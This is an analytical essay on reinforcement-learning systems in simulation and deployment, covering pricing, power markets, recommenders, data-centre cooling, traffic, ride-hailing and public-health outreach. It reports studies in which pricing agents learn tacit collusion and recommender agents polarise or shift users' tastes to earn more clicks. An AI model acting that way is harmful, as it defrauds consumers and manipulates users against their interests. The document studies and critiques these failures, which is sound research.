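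Two further tests support this reading. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish rivals, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Sellers that gave little weight to future profits also priced more competitively. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, of which as much as 12 points could come from rounding to the nearest available price. The gain rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.

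Adding competitors helped buyers, but the gain was still 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. Early laboratory studies with people found tacit collusion rare among three sellers and almost absent among four, although some later ones found levels similar to the algorithms'. A competitor that entered and left at random disrupted the sellers most. The gain then fell below 60 per cent, punishments were mild, and undercutting was often profitable.

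The most serious objection is that learning takes too long. With settings in the middle of the range tested, the sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take eight years if they changed prices every five minutes, and few companies would let a program experiment on their customers for so long. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise well before learning is complete, and that firms could do much of the training in a simulator. They tested the second point by pairing each trained seller with one it had not trained with. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of the coordination had been specific to the original partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Faster learning methods might shorten this further, but they did not test any.

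Others object that the simulated market is too simple, because sellers see each other's prices perfectly, demand is steady, and everyone uses the same kind of software. When demand varied randomly, the gain fell to between 70 and 80 per cent. In Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues' *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, sellers cannot observe their competitors perfectly. Given enough time, they still learn to collude, and they start price wars after a fall in demand as well as after real cheating. This partly answers the objection about simplicity, but not the one about time. In the 2020 article, the researchers also accept that they changed only one feature of the market at a time, and that sellers running different kinds of software might find coordination harder. Records of petrol prices are a better test of whether such collusion happens in real markets.

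If it does, it will be hard to prosecute, because competition law generally targets explicit agreements and these sellers leave no trace of one. But an authority could demand the software and test it with the same forced price cut, which it cannot do with a human manager.

### Bidders in simulated electricity markets

Electricity is sold in similar markets. Generating companies submit a price and a quantity, and the system operator decides which bids to accept. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning in Deregulated Power Market* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 150 works on RL in this field. Companies use simulations to work out how to bid when their competitors keep adjusting. Operators can use the same simulations to test a new market rule before introducing it, by letting simulated companies bid under it and checking whether any of them gains by abusing market power.

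Most such research looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no company could improve on by changing its own bid alone. In about half of Calvano and colleagues' main sessions, both sellers reached a Nash equilibrium, yet prices were just as high as in the other sessions. When the same companies meet repeatedly, there can be many equilibria, some competitive and some collusive, so an operator who trains simulated bidders until they settle may have found only one of several outcomes the rule can produce.

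Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated companies should train without communicating, partly to reduce the risk of collusion. This prevents them from explicitly exchanging plans, but the sellers in the pricing experiments never exchanged any. Companies that can see past bids or market prices may need no other communication to punish one another. Bidders in an electricity auction may or may not learn to do this. Meeting the same few competitors every day should make it easier, while changing demand and power-station outages should make it harder.

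An operator would also have to distinguish collusion from ordinary market power. Suppose demand is 100 MW and two companies can each supply 80 MW at a cost of €20 per MWh. The market pays every accepted bidder the highest accepted price, up to a cap of €100. If the first company bids €20, the second can bid €100, sell the remaining 20 MW and make a profit of €1,600 an hour, whereas matching the first bid would earn it no profit. The first company sells 80 MW at €100 and has no reason to change its bid. The price reaches the cap even though neither company has any memory or has punished the other. If each could supply the whole 100 MW, a price of €100 would be much harder to explain without coordination. Market power calls for more capacity or a lower cap, while collusion calls for changes in what bidders can see or how their software learns.

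### Recommenders that change their users

In a pricing experiment, the simulated customers keep the same tastes throughout. A recommender, however, may be able to change what people like, and if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, it can earn more reward by shifting people toward those. Testing this on real people without their consent would be hard to justify, so researchers have used simulated users instead.

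In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a Q-learning agent to make 30 recommendations to each user. Every recommendation came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the agent earned a point for each click. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. The crucial assumption was that a post from the opposing side makes users more partisan and so more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

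The agent learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and did the reverse with right-wing users. For the rest of the session, it showed both groups posts from their own side. It mostly showed centrist posts to centrists, whom opposing posts did not polarise. The strategy carried over to kinds of user that were not in its training.

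Such a strategy brings more clicks overall only if it raises the user's click rate enough. Thirty left-wing posts would bring an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If eight of the thirty are right-wing, those eight bring only 0.8, so the other 22 must bring more than 11.2, which means raising the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40 to at least 51 per cent. At the limit of 75 per cent, the total would be 17.3 clicks. An agent that made only ten recommendations could not make up for the clicks lost on those eight posts at any click rate, and one that optimised only for the next click would never show them.

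However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude rule earned rewards similar to the agent's. The rule recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. A company could have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward, yet the agent learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

They define user tampering by comparing two worlds, one in which recommendations affect users' preferences and one in which they don't. An agent exploits user tampering if, in some situation, the same training would lead it to make different recommendations in the two worlds. A simulator can run both, but a company with real users has only the first, so it cannot apply the definition directly.

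Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent tastes as directions on a circle. Engagement is high when an item points the same way as the user's current taste. All the users start with tastes near 130 degrees, but users with tastes around 270 degrees choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. Tastes change according to a model from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be convenient, given what they are shown.

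The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with an RL agent that plans ahead. They also scored the items users chose against two other sets of tastes: those the users had at the start, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Tastes used to judge the chosen items | Short-sighted | RL | RL with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
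| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The RL agent achieved 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted recommender, largely by moving users to one part of the circle. Their eventual choices were worth nothing to them when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, though less far, so planning ahead made the effect worse but was not its only cause.

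The last column shows an agent whose reward gives equal weight to all three rows. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but in the table its engagement is 30 per cent below that of the ordinary RL agent and 8 per cent below that of the short-sighted one. A company that depends on advertising might not consider either loss slight.

These scores depend on knowing what users prefer, which no company does. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model to infer users' tastes from records of what they had been shown and had chosen. It ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the score of the harmful one, an RL agent trained on the inferred model without the penalty. The estimated combined score was 7.17, while the true figure was 3.36. A company using this method might pick the better of two recommenders and still underestimate how much the worse one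 changes people.

The results of both studies depend on strong assumptions about people. If posts from the other side made users more moderate, Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent would have no incentive to show partisans those posts. If people were equally predictable everywhere on Carroll and colleagues' circle, the RL agent would lose one of its main incentives to move them. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which an RL agent would act on its incentive to manipulate. They also doubt whether people have fixed preferences of the kind the model assumes. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research on social media to support their assumption about polarisation but call their version of it greatly simplified.

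### Possibility and frequency

A single simulation can refute a general claim. A company cannot argue that pricing software is unable to collude unless told to, or that a rising reward must mean better service, because simulations have produced counterexamples to both claims. They also identify conditions worth checking in a real system, such as whether sellers can see each other's past prices or how many recommendations ahead an agent plans.

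These studies do not show how often deployed systems fail. Pan and colleagues wrote their nine rewards in order to study failure, so the five harmful ones do not indicate what share of the rewards in use are harmful. The 1,000 pricing sessions give a frequency of collusion, but only among identical programs in one invented market. Estimating that rate for deployed systems would take a sample of them, along with records of the prices people paid or the posts they saw.

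## Field trials and operator reports in energy

Most of the energy equipment that RL has controlled outside a simulator is for cooling. A large cooling plant already has sensors and remote controls, and its owner can restore the old settings if the software performs badly. The best-known examples are in data centres. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that a typical data centre spends 30 to 40 per cent of its energy on cooling.

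The evidence is limited, and much of it comes from the companies that built the systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

### Google moves from advice to control

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40 per cent.

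*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that the 40 per cent claim was later criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It attributes the criticism to Lazic, Lu and colleagues, who described another Google cooling system in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. Their introduction is more favourable, however, and credits DeepMind with demonstrating that machine learning can make a data centre more efficient. The criticism is reasonable whoever made it first, because the 40 per cent is a company's figure for its own product.

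By August 2018 the software was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that it collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software chooses the combination with the lowest predicted use that stays within safety limits. It discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. Google's operators set the limits, and equipment at the site checks each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. The operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. This counts as routine operation in 2018, but the announcement is not evidence of what Google runs today.

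The operators prompted the change to automatic control. They told the developers that the recommendations had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the work over more equipment, but took too much effort to carry out. Whittlestone and colleagues expected people to lose their role in such decisions because they are too slow, and this happened at Google, where the system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day.

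Gamble and Gao report energy savings of 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent nine months later, based on the electricity used per unit of cooling compared with performance before the software took control. They attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. But the weather also changed over those months, and the software used cold winter conditions to produce colder water. They do not describe a data centre that kept the old controls for comparison.

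The 30 per cent saving is also measured per unit of cooling, so it is a poor guide to Google's total consumption. If electricity per unit of cooling fell by 30 per cent while the servers' heat doubled, the cooling plant would use 40 per cent more electricity than before.

The software may have saved less under direct control than when it only gave advice. Google's engineers restricted it to a narrower range of settings than they thought it could use, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this safety margin reduced the savings. The difference between the 40 per cent reported for advice and the 30 per cent reported for direct control doesn't measure the margin's effect, since the two figures may come from different sites and methods.

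### Prediction or reinforcement learning?

Gamble and Gao never call the system in Google's data centres reinforcement learning (RL). Whittlestone and colleagues list it as deep RL, while Rawat does not count it because no public first-hand source shows an RL controller. The most useful evidence comes from a later project at commercial buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe their core algorithm in detail and say that it resembles the one in Google's data centres.

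The control software uses neural networks to predict how much energy a cooling plant will use over the next 15 minutes after a given action. Every five minutes it scores up to 100,000 combinations of settings and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It also retrains every day on the results of its own choices. This makes it reinforcement learning, because it improves its policy by trial and error, although an engineer could fairly call the five-minute selection step prediction plus optimisation.

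If Google's system worked the same way, both labels fit it, but neither implies much long-range planning. Luo and colleagues' networks looked three steps ahead, and a hand-written rule set how many chillers to run, the decision with the longest-lasting consequences.

### Alternating days at two buildings

Luo and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that supplies building controls. They tested their agent at a university and at a complex containing a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At both sites, machines called chillers cool the water used to cool the buildings, and cooling towers outside release the heat, partly by evaporation. The agent could change 12 settings, including water temperatures, the flow through the pumps and the number of towers in use. Its reward was the negative of the cooling plant's energy use.

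Each trial lasted three months. The agent and Trane's conventional controller alternated daily, so that both would run under similar weather and occupancy. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still had an effect. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

A comparison of two controllers can exaggerate the savings if they ran in different weather. Suppose a new controller uses 80 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a cool hour and 190 in a hot hour, while the old one uses 100 and 200. The real savings are 20 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot ones. But if three-quarters of the new controller's hours are cool and three-quarters of the old one's are hot, their hourly averages are 107.5 and 175 kWh, an apparent saving of 39 per cent. A comparison with past performance, like Google's, is open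 to this kind of error.

The agent saved about 9 per cent of the plant's energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controllers before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. The savings grew during the trials, but Luo and colleagues can't say whether the cause was more data, software repairs or cooler autumn weather. Neither trial covered a full year.

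The agent saved the least energy in hot weather, when demand for cooling was high, because the equipment was running close to its maximum and there were few choices left to improve. Hot weather is also when air-conditioning puts the most strain on many electricity grids. The reward counts a kWh saved on a mild night the same as one saved on the hottest afternoon, so a building could cut its annual energy use by a tenth and do little to relieve the local grid at its peak. Luo and colleagues do not report the effect on peak demand or on bills.

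They do not report water use either. One of the agent's better strategies was to run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. This might evaporate more water, but more efficient chillers would also leave less heat for the towers to remove, so total water use could rise or fall. The agent's objective did not account for it.

### Eighty-three limits

Luo and colleagues call energy use a "natural reward function". Most of what the building managers wanted besides saving energy was expressed as limits, with 59 on the agent's actions and 24 on what the sensors should show afterwards.

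Drawing up the list was difficult because the managers, who could judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, had never had to write down every unacceptable one in advance. The researchers considered replacing strict limits with penalties but found it very hard to get anyone to say how large each penalty should be. Sometimes no action satisfied all the limits, and the software had to hand control back to the conventional system.

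The researchers found other mistakes by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times the conventional controller took an action that the agent would also have taken if its limits had allowed it. Trane then agreed to relax the limits. The specification also included restrictions that the managers turned out not to want, whereas theorists worry mainly about goals that designers leave out. Identifying those restrictions required a working controller.

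Luo and colleagues also used the limits to measure comfort. They say the agent kept occupants as comfortable as before by respecting the limits, which it did most of the time and about as often as the conventional controller. But one of their examples is a limit on the temperature of the chilled water, which is only a proxy for the temperature in a clinic's waiting room. They report no survey of occupants, and their measure would not detect a badly cooled apartment if no sensor there had a limit attached.

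Even a simple limit depends on the sensor that measures it. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still keep the main reading at 45°F. This was a useful correction if the main pipe's sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been reading 2°F too low, the water in the main pipe would have been at 47°F, above the limit, despite the 45°F reading.

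### Why the agents experimented on real equipment

A conventional controller produces years of records, but it tends to respond to the same conditions in the same way, so the records show little about what other actions would have done. Luo and colleagues' early networks learned to ignore the agent's actions and predict energy use from the other readings alone. The researchers eventually trained on data from the period when the agent was in control and discarded roughly ten times as much data from the old controller.

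Lazic and colleagues tested a controller that adjusts fans and water valves on the server floor of a large Google data centre. It makes small random changes within a safe range, uses the results to fit a simple model of how temperature and air pressure respond, and then plans with that model, revising the plan every 30 seconds. They call this reinforcement learning, although many engineers would call it model-predictive control, the term in their paper's title.

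The researchers compared two models for controlling a data centre's cooling, one based on three hours of random changes and the other on a week of ordinary records. Each model controlled the cooling for about a day. Under similar conditions, power and water cost 110.2 with the model based on random changes and 117.9 with the other, on the researchers' own scale. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that this work reduced costs by 17.9 per cent.

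Ordinary records are sometimes useful. The same paper reports that Zhan and colleagues used offline RL to achieve energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre. Perhaps the operators there had varied their settings more.

Where the records are poor, the agent has to learn by experimenting, which can affect the people who use the system. At Luo and colleagues' two sites, the agent tried a promising but uncertain action 5 per cent of the time in occupied buildings. The researchers describe many discussions with the building managers, but none with the people who lived, shopped or had medical appointments there. The risk to these people was probably small, because the limits also applied to experiments and the researchers or Trane could switch the agent off. The same rate of experimentation could be harder to justify in a district heating system or a power grid.

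### Meta's fans

Meta (2022) explains that its engineers avoided experimenting on a live data centre because one miscalculation could cause a loss of power. They instead built a simulator of the building and its cooling system, and trained an RL agent in it on both historical conditions and conditions the data centre had not yet experienced.

In 2021 the agent began controlling airflow at one group of data centres. These buildings draw in outside air, filter it, and cool or humidify it with water when necessary. Large supply fans push the air to the servers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that over a couple of years the agent cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, on average. Temperatures stayed within the required range. The company compared the agent's airflow settings with those of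 the original control system and does not describe a control group.

A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so cutting airflow by only about 7 per cent saves 20 per cent of fan energy. Water use depends on how much air has to be cooled or humidified, which may be why it fell much less than fan energy. Meta remarks that reductions in airflow convert easily into energy savings, so its engineers may have calculated the 20 per cent saving from the airflow instead of measuring it.

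The figure also leaves out the servers' own fans, which Lazic and colleagues point out have to work harder when too little cool air flows through the racks. Meta's engineers guarded against this with limits on temperature and air pressure, but they published no figure for these fans. An agent that saved energy in the supply fans by shifting work to thousands of small server fans would score well on Meta's measure.

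By 2024 Meta was extending the agent to its other existing data centres. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) states that the approach now covers the company's air-cooled data centres and is no longer an experiment. This is the most recent report of routine operation among these cases, but it is a promotional article by a visiting video maker. It repeats the pilot's savings and gives no fleet-wide measurements. It adds that most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, so the supply-fan results may not apply to them.

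### What the savings are percentages of

The headline figures are easy to misread because each has a different base.

| System | Reported saving | Compared with | Period | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, direct control | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control | Nine months to mid-2018 | Routine operation |
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy | Tuned conventional controller, on alternate days | Three months at each site | Field trial |
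| Meta | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | Settings of the original control system | About two years from 2021 | Field trial, later routine operation |

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, including 35 GWh for cooling, of which supply fans use 10 GWh. A 30 per cent cut in cooling energy saves 10.5 GWh, and a 20 per cent cut in fan energy saves 2 GWh. The smallest percentage energy savings in the table come from the best trial, which is common when a stricter comparison removes other explanations.

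The direct gains went to the companies and building owners that pay for the electricity. Other people benefit if lower demand reduces pollution, or if cooling servers with less water leaves more for others in a dry region. Of the three systems, only Meta's has a published figure for water. Lazic and colleagues included water in their controller's objective, but measured it by how far valves on the server floor were open. That water returns to the chillers to be cooled again, so the measure does not directly count the water that evaporates from the towers.

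Data centres are also a favourable setting. Luo and colleagues note that Google's data centres need a fairly steady amount of cooling, while demand in a commercial building changes with how many people are inside. Servers also only need the temperature to stay within specification, whereas people have preferences about comfort.

### Homes and offices

Field trials in homes and offices are much smaller. The three that Luo and colleagues list controlled one room in an office building, one floor of another, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses. Luo and colleagues don't report how the trials affected bills or comfort.

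The choice of reward would matter more in a house than in a data centre. An agent that minimises energy use might let a hot-water tank cool between showers. This saves electricity, but if two people shower in succession, the second could get a cold shower, which neither the energy meter nor the bill would record. An agent that minimises the bill might heat the tank at three in the morning, when electricity is cheap, and use more energy in total because some of the heat escapes before breakfast.

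Electric cars create a further problem, because agents that each serve their own household can together overload the local network. Suppose 30 households share a transformer that can supply 150 kilowatts (kW), and each has a car charger that draws 7 kW. If the price drops at midnight and every agent starts charging, the cars alone need 210 kW. Each agent still earns its full reward, because it is charging at the cheapest hour. A trial in 20 scattered houses would not reveal this problem, since the houses might all be on different transformers. Researchers would have to install agents in most of the houses on a street and measure the load on the transformer as well as each household's bill.

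### People still run transmission grids

People still operate transmission grids from control centres, and RL "could assist" them, according to van der Sar and colleagues in 2025. By their account, no transmission grid runs on RL without a human deciding, though their paper concentrates on switching and may not cover every pilot of other kinds of grid control. RTE, the French grid company, started its competitions partly to find out whether RL could support operators in real time and when planning ahead. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that RL could distribute power more efficiently "in theory".

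Diao, Duan and colleagues piloted a learned grid controller at the control centre of Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. Where the pilot falls on the scale depends on whether the controller's output stayed in software, went to operators as advice, or reached the equipment directly, as in Meta's pilot.

Google's experience suggests that an advisory tool, though it seems the cautious choice for a control room, may not stay advisory. Checking and carrying out good recommendations every few minutes is tiring, and Google's operators asked for the software to do the work itself. A grid company that introduces such a tool could record how often operators reject its advice and what would have happened if they had followed it. Without those records, the company would have little evidence for deciding whether to agree if its own operators made the same request. Google could agree knowing that a mistake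 would mainly affect its own servers, but a mistake on a transmission grid could cut off power to people who had no part in the decision.

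## Field trials in transport and public services

Trials in transport and public services test both the software and researchers' assumptions about people, because a cyclist can turn down a payment and a mother can hang up the phone. A cooling plant, by contrast, carries out whatever setting the software selects. In most of these trials, the system's objective was something easy to count, such as accepted offers, fares or seconds of listening.

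### Paying cyclists in Mainz

*Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems* (Singla, Santoni and colleagues, 2015) presents a bandit algorithm that offers to pay cyclists to take a bike from an overfull station or return one to an empty station. It chooses among possible payments and learns how often people accept each one. The highest payment is rarely the best because the budget is limited. If F(p) is the share of people who would accept a payment p, B the budget and N the number of people expected, the best fixed payment maximises the smaller of F(p) and B/(Np).

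Suppose €50 has to cover offers to 100 cyclists. At €0.50, 30 of them accept and €35 is left over. At €1, 60 would accept, but the money runs out after 50. At €2, it runs out after 25. The best of these payments is €1, which gets the most offers accepted. The formula counts every accepted offer equally, regardless of how many riders the moved bike will help.

The bandit ran only in simulation, using rental records from Boston and a survey of cyclists in Mainz, Germany. Singla and colleagues then ran a 30-day pilot with Mainz's bike-sharing scheme, which a public transport company operates. The pilot did not test RL, because it had too few participants for a bandit to learn from. Instead, the researchers used the survey to calculate a fixed payment, which they offered cyclists only for picking up bikes.

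Participants accepted about 60 per cent of the offers, and were less likely to accept the further they had to walk. The researchers counted an offer as rejected when the person rented a bike somewhere else, so the figure may miss people who saw an offer and took the bus. The pilot had no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure whether fewer people arrived at an empty or full station. Most participants collected five payments or fewer, while a few collected more than 50. Most of the payments were for bikes in the city centre, so people who started their journeys elsewhere probably had fewer chances to earn one.

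Few field trials of RL in bike-sharing have been published, although operators may have run some privately. In *Designing Dynamic Pricing for Bike-sharing Systems via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation*, Mitomi and Makinoshima (2025) simulate a scheme with 289 stations and report that their prices kept bikes balanced across stations without any trucks.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

When one driver on a busy highway taps the brakes, the drivers behind may each brake a little harder, until cars further back come to a stop. In November 2022 a group of American universities tried to smooth out these stop-and-go waves on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The researchers put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour for five days. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* names Nissan and the Tennessee Department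 of Transportation as partners. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the researchers trained more than 150 drivers for the test.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the RL controllers, which adjusted speed but did not steer. In the training simulation, the lead car replayed speeds recorded on the real highway. The agent drove the car behind it, and a model of human behaviour drove the next 24. The researchers judged the agent by how smoothly those 24 cars moved. In the field, a central planner also sent the cars target speeds, chosen to reduce energy use and keep traffic flowing. Its data on traffic ahead were about three minutes old. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres in that time, so the planner had to predict conditions as well as measure them.

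*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a post from the University of California, Berkeley, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars, not across the whole highway. At the ratio used in training, 100 controlled cars could influence 2,400 others at any one time, while the highway's cameras record more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The fleet also tested several controllers, some based on conventional mathematical models, so a figure for the whole fleet would not isolate RL's contribution. Five mornings is also a small sample, because weather and accidents change traffic from day to day.

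An energy figure also leaves out how other drivers experienced the test. A car that holds a steady speed may leave a gap ahead, which can annoy the driver behind and tempt drivers in the next lane to cut in. The trained drivers had agreed to take part, but commuters had no practical way to opt out. Measuring the effect on them took nearly 300 roadside cameras, an example of the demand for sensors that worries Whittlestone and colleagues.

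Later work has used the same cameras. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of traffic in 2024 to estimate how much pollution smoother driving could prevent. It does not measure what the 100 cars achieved. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) examines a different use of RL on Interstate 24, in which several agents set the speed limits. These limits affect every driver on the road, so the choice of reward matters to more people than it did in the test with 100 cars.

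### Dispatching drivers at DiDi and Lyft

Ride-hailing companies have to decide which driver to send to which passenger. Sending the nearest driver can leave the next passenger with a much longer wait, and it ignores where the driver will end up. The Chinese company DiDi and the American company Lyft use RL to estimate how much a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. A conventional optimiser then uses these estimates to match drivers with passengers.

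Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain how this works at Lyft. The system scores each possible match by its advantage:

advantage = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the payment for the trip, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the trip's duration and γ is the discount factor. V(s) is what an average driver would expect to earn over the next few hours starting from the present location, and V(s′) is the same estimate for the destination.

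Suppose a driver can expect to earn $90 from the present location. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, two requests compare as follows.

| Trip | Payment | Expected later earnings at the destination | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a distant suburb | $30 | $60 | $0 |
| To the airport | $18 | $85 | $13 |

The system ranks the airport trip higher, although it pays $12 less. This suits a driver who plans to work all day, but a driver who wants to stop after one more trip loses $12. The passenger going to the suburb may also have to wait longer. A reward based on drivers' earnings can therefore affect which passengers get a car, much as a reward based on total trips can affect which districts get bikes.

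Azagirre and colleagues call r the driver's earnings in one place and the trip fare in another. These differ if the company keeps part of the fare, and neither subtracts the driver's fuel costs. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) similarly uses the term "Total Driver Income" for a reward that sums the prices of completed trips. For quiet periods, when it prioritizes passengers' experience, it uses a different reward based on the distance drivers travel to pick up passengers.

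Lyft tested its system in 2021 by switching it on and off across whole regions. Dividing drivers into two groups would not have worked, because moving one driver across town would also change everyone else's choices. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the researchers needed periods of more than four hours and discarded data from around each change.

With the new system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13 per cent. If 10 per cent of requests had previously failed, for example, the new rate would be 8.7 per cent. Cancellations by passengers fell by 3 per cent and five-star ratings rose by 1 per cent. Lyft estimated that the change would add more than $30 million a year to its revenue, and later in 2021 it introduced the system everywhere it operated.

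Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked for Lyft at some point, conclude that drivers, passengers and the company all benefited. But their table of results omits drivers' pay, hours and costs, and the evidence that drivers benefited is an estimate of extra trips and "higher earnings opportunities". The table also does not show whether the 13 per cent improvement reached every neighbourhood. An experiment that switches every few hours cannot detect slower changes. If better pay attracted more drivers over several months, each might get fewer trips and earn no more than before.

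DiDi's test did measure drivers' income. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports on a two-week trial of a limited version of the system in five cities outside China. According to Rawat, the new and old systems alternated every three hours, and drivers' income rose by an average of 1.342 per cent. The gains came mainly from the larger cities, while the smallest markets saw no change or a slight loss. If DiDi's markets settled as slowly as Lyft's, the three-hour periods would have made the difference between the two systems harder to measure.

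### Testing travellers at the Greek border

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Greece used a bandit algorithm called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test, as Bastani and colleagues described in 2021. A border authority with too few tests for everyone has reason to test a traveller both to find infections and to learn how common infection is among similar travellers.

Suppose 8,000 people arrive from country A, where 0.2 per cent are infected, and 2,000 from country B, where 2 per cent are. The authority has 1,000 tests. Testing people at random finds about 5.6 cases on average, and using every test on arrivals from B finds 20. If the authority keeps 200 tests for arrivals from A, it finds about 16.4 cases, but it has a chance of noticing an outbreak there. If infections in A rose to 4 per cent, those 200 tests would find about eight cases, all of which the authority would miss if it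 tested only arrivals from B.

Measuring the benefit of such a system is harder, because nobody knows how many untested travellers were infected. Researchers have to estimate how many cases random testing would have found. In this example, the 200 tests on arrivals from A would find no infections about two times in three. In that case, the researchers would estimate that random testing finds 4 cases, a quarter of what the bandit found. If one of the 200 tests came back positive, the estimate would double to 8, and the bandit would seem about twice as good as random testing instead of four times as good.

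Counting cases also leaves out the burden on travellers. Under the mixed plan, 40 per cent of people from B have to take a test, compared with 2.5 per cent of people from A. With more personal data, the authority could divide travellers into narrower groups and spare some of them a test, but everyone would have to reveal more about themselves.

### Calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report that about 90 per cent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and that roughly 22 per cent drop out within three months. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that about 40 per cent of the women heard no more than 30 seconds of half the calls they answered. Health workers can phone women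 to encourage them to listen, but have time to call only a few each week.

A system called SAHELI chooses which women to phone. It is based on a restless bandit. Unlike an ordinary bandit, this models how each woman's listening may change from week to week, whether or not anyone phones her. Each week, the reward is 1 for each woman who listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The messages last about a minute on average.

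The system ranks women by how much a call would help rather than by how little they listen. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 10 to 15 per cent and another's from 40 to 70 per cent. A system that counted only next week's listening would score the first call 0.05 and the second 0.3, so the health worker would phone the second woman. This gives the most listening per call, but it can repeatedly pass over the women who are hardest to reach. SAHELI uses a score called the Whittle index, which also takes later weeks into account, but it still favours the women for whom a call makes the most difference.

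The first version learned from past records to predict how each woman would respond and then planned the calls, which is closer to prediction plus planning than to learning by trial and error. Mate and colleagues compared this system with calling women in rotation and with making no calls, in a seven-week trial of 23,003 women that Verma and colleagues summarise. Listening declined in all three groups. Compared with no calls, the decline was 32 per cent smaller with the system's calls and 5 per cent smaller with calls in rotation.

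The better test of the software is the comparison with calls in rotation. The decline was 28 per cent smaller with the software, but if the two methods worked equally well, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.098).

Researchers later trained the prediction model to improve the choice of whom to call rather than to predict as accurately as possible, so mistakes about women who would not have been called anyway no longer mattered much. They tested it on three groups of 3,000 women. One group received calls chosen by the new version, another received calls chosen by the old version, and the third received no calls. The new version prevented 31 per cent of the decline and the old one 10 per cent. The old version had prevented 32 per cent in the first trial, so these percentages can vary a lot between groups of women.

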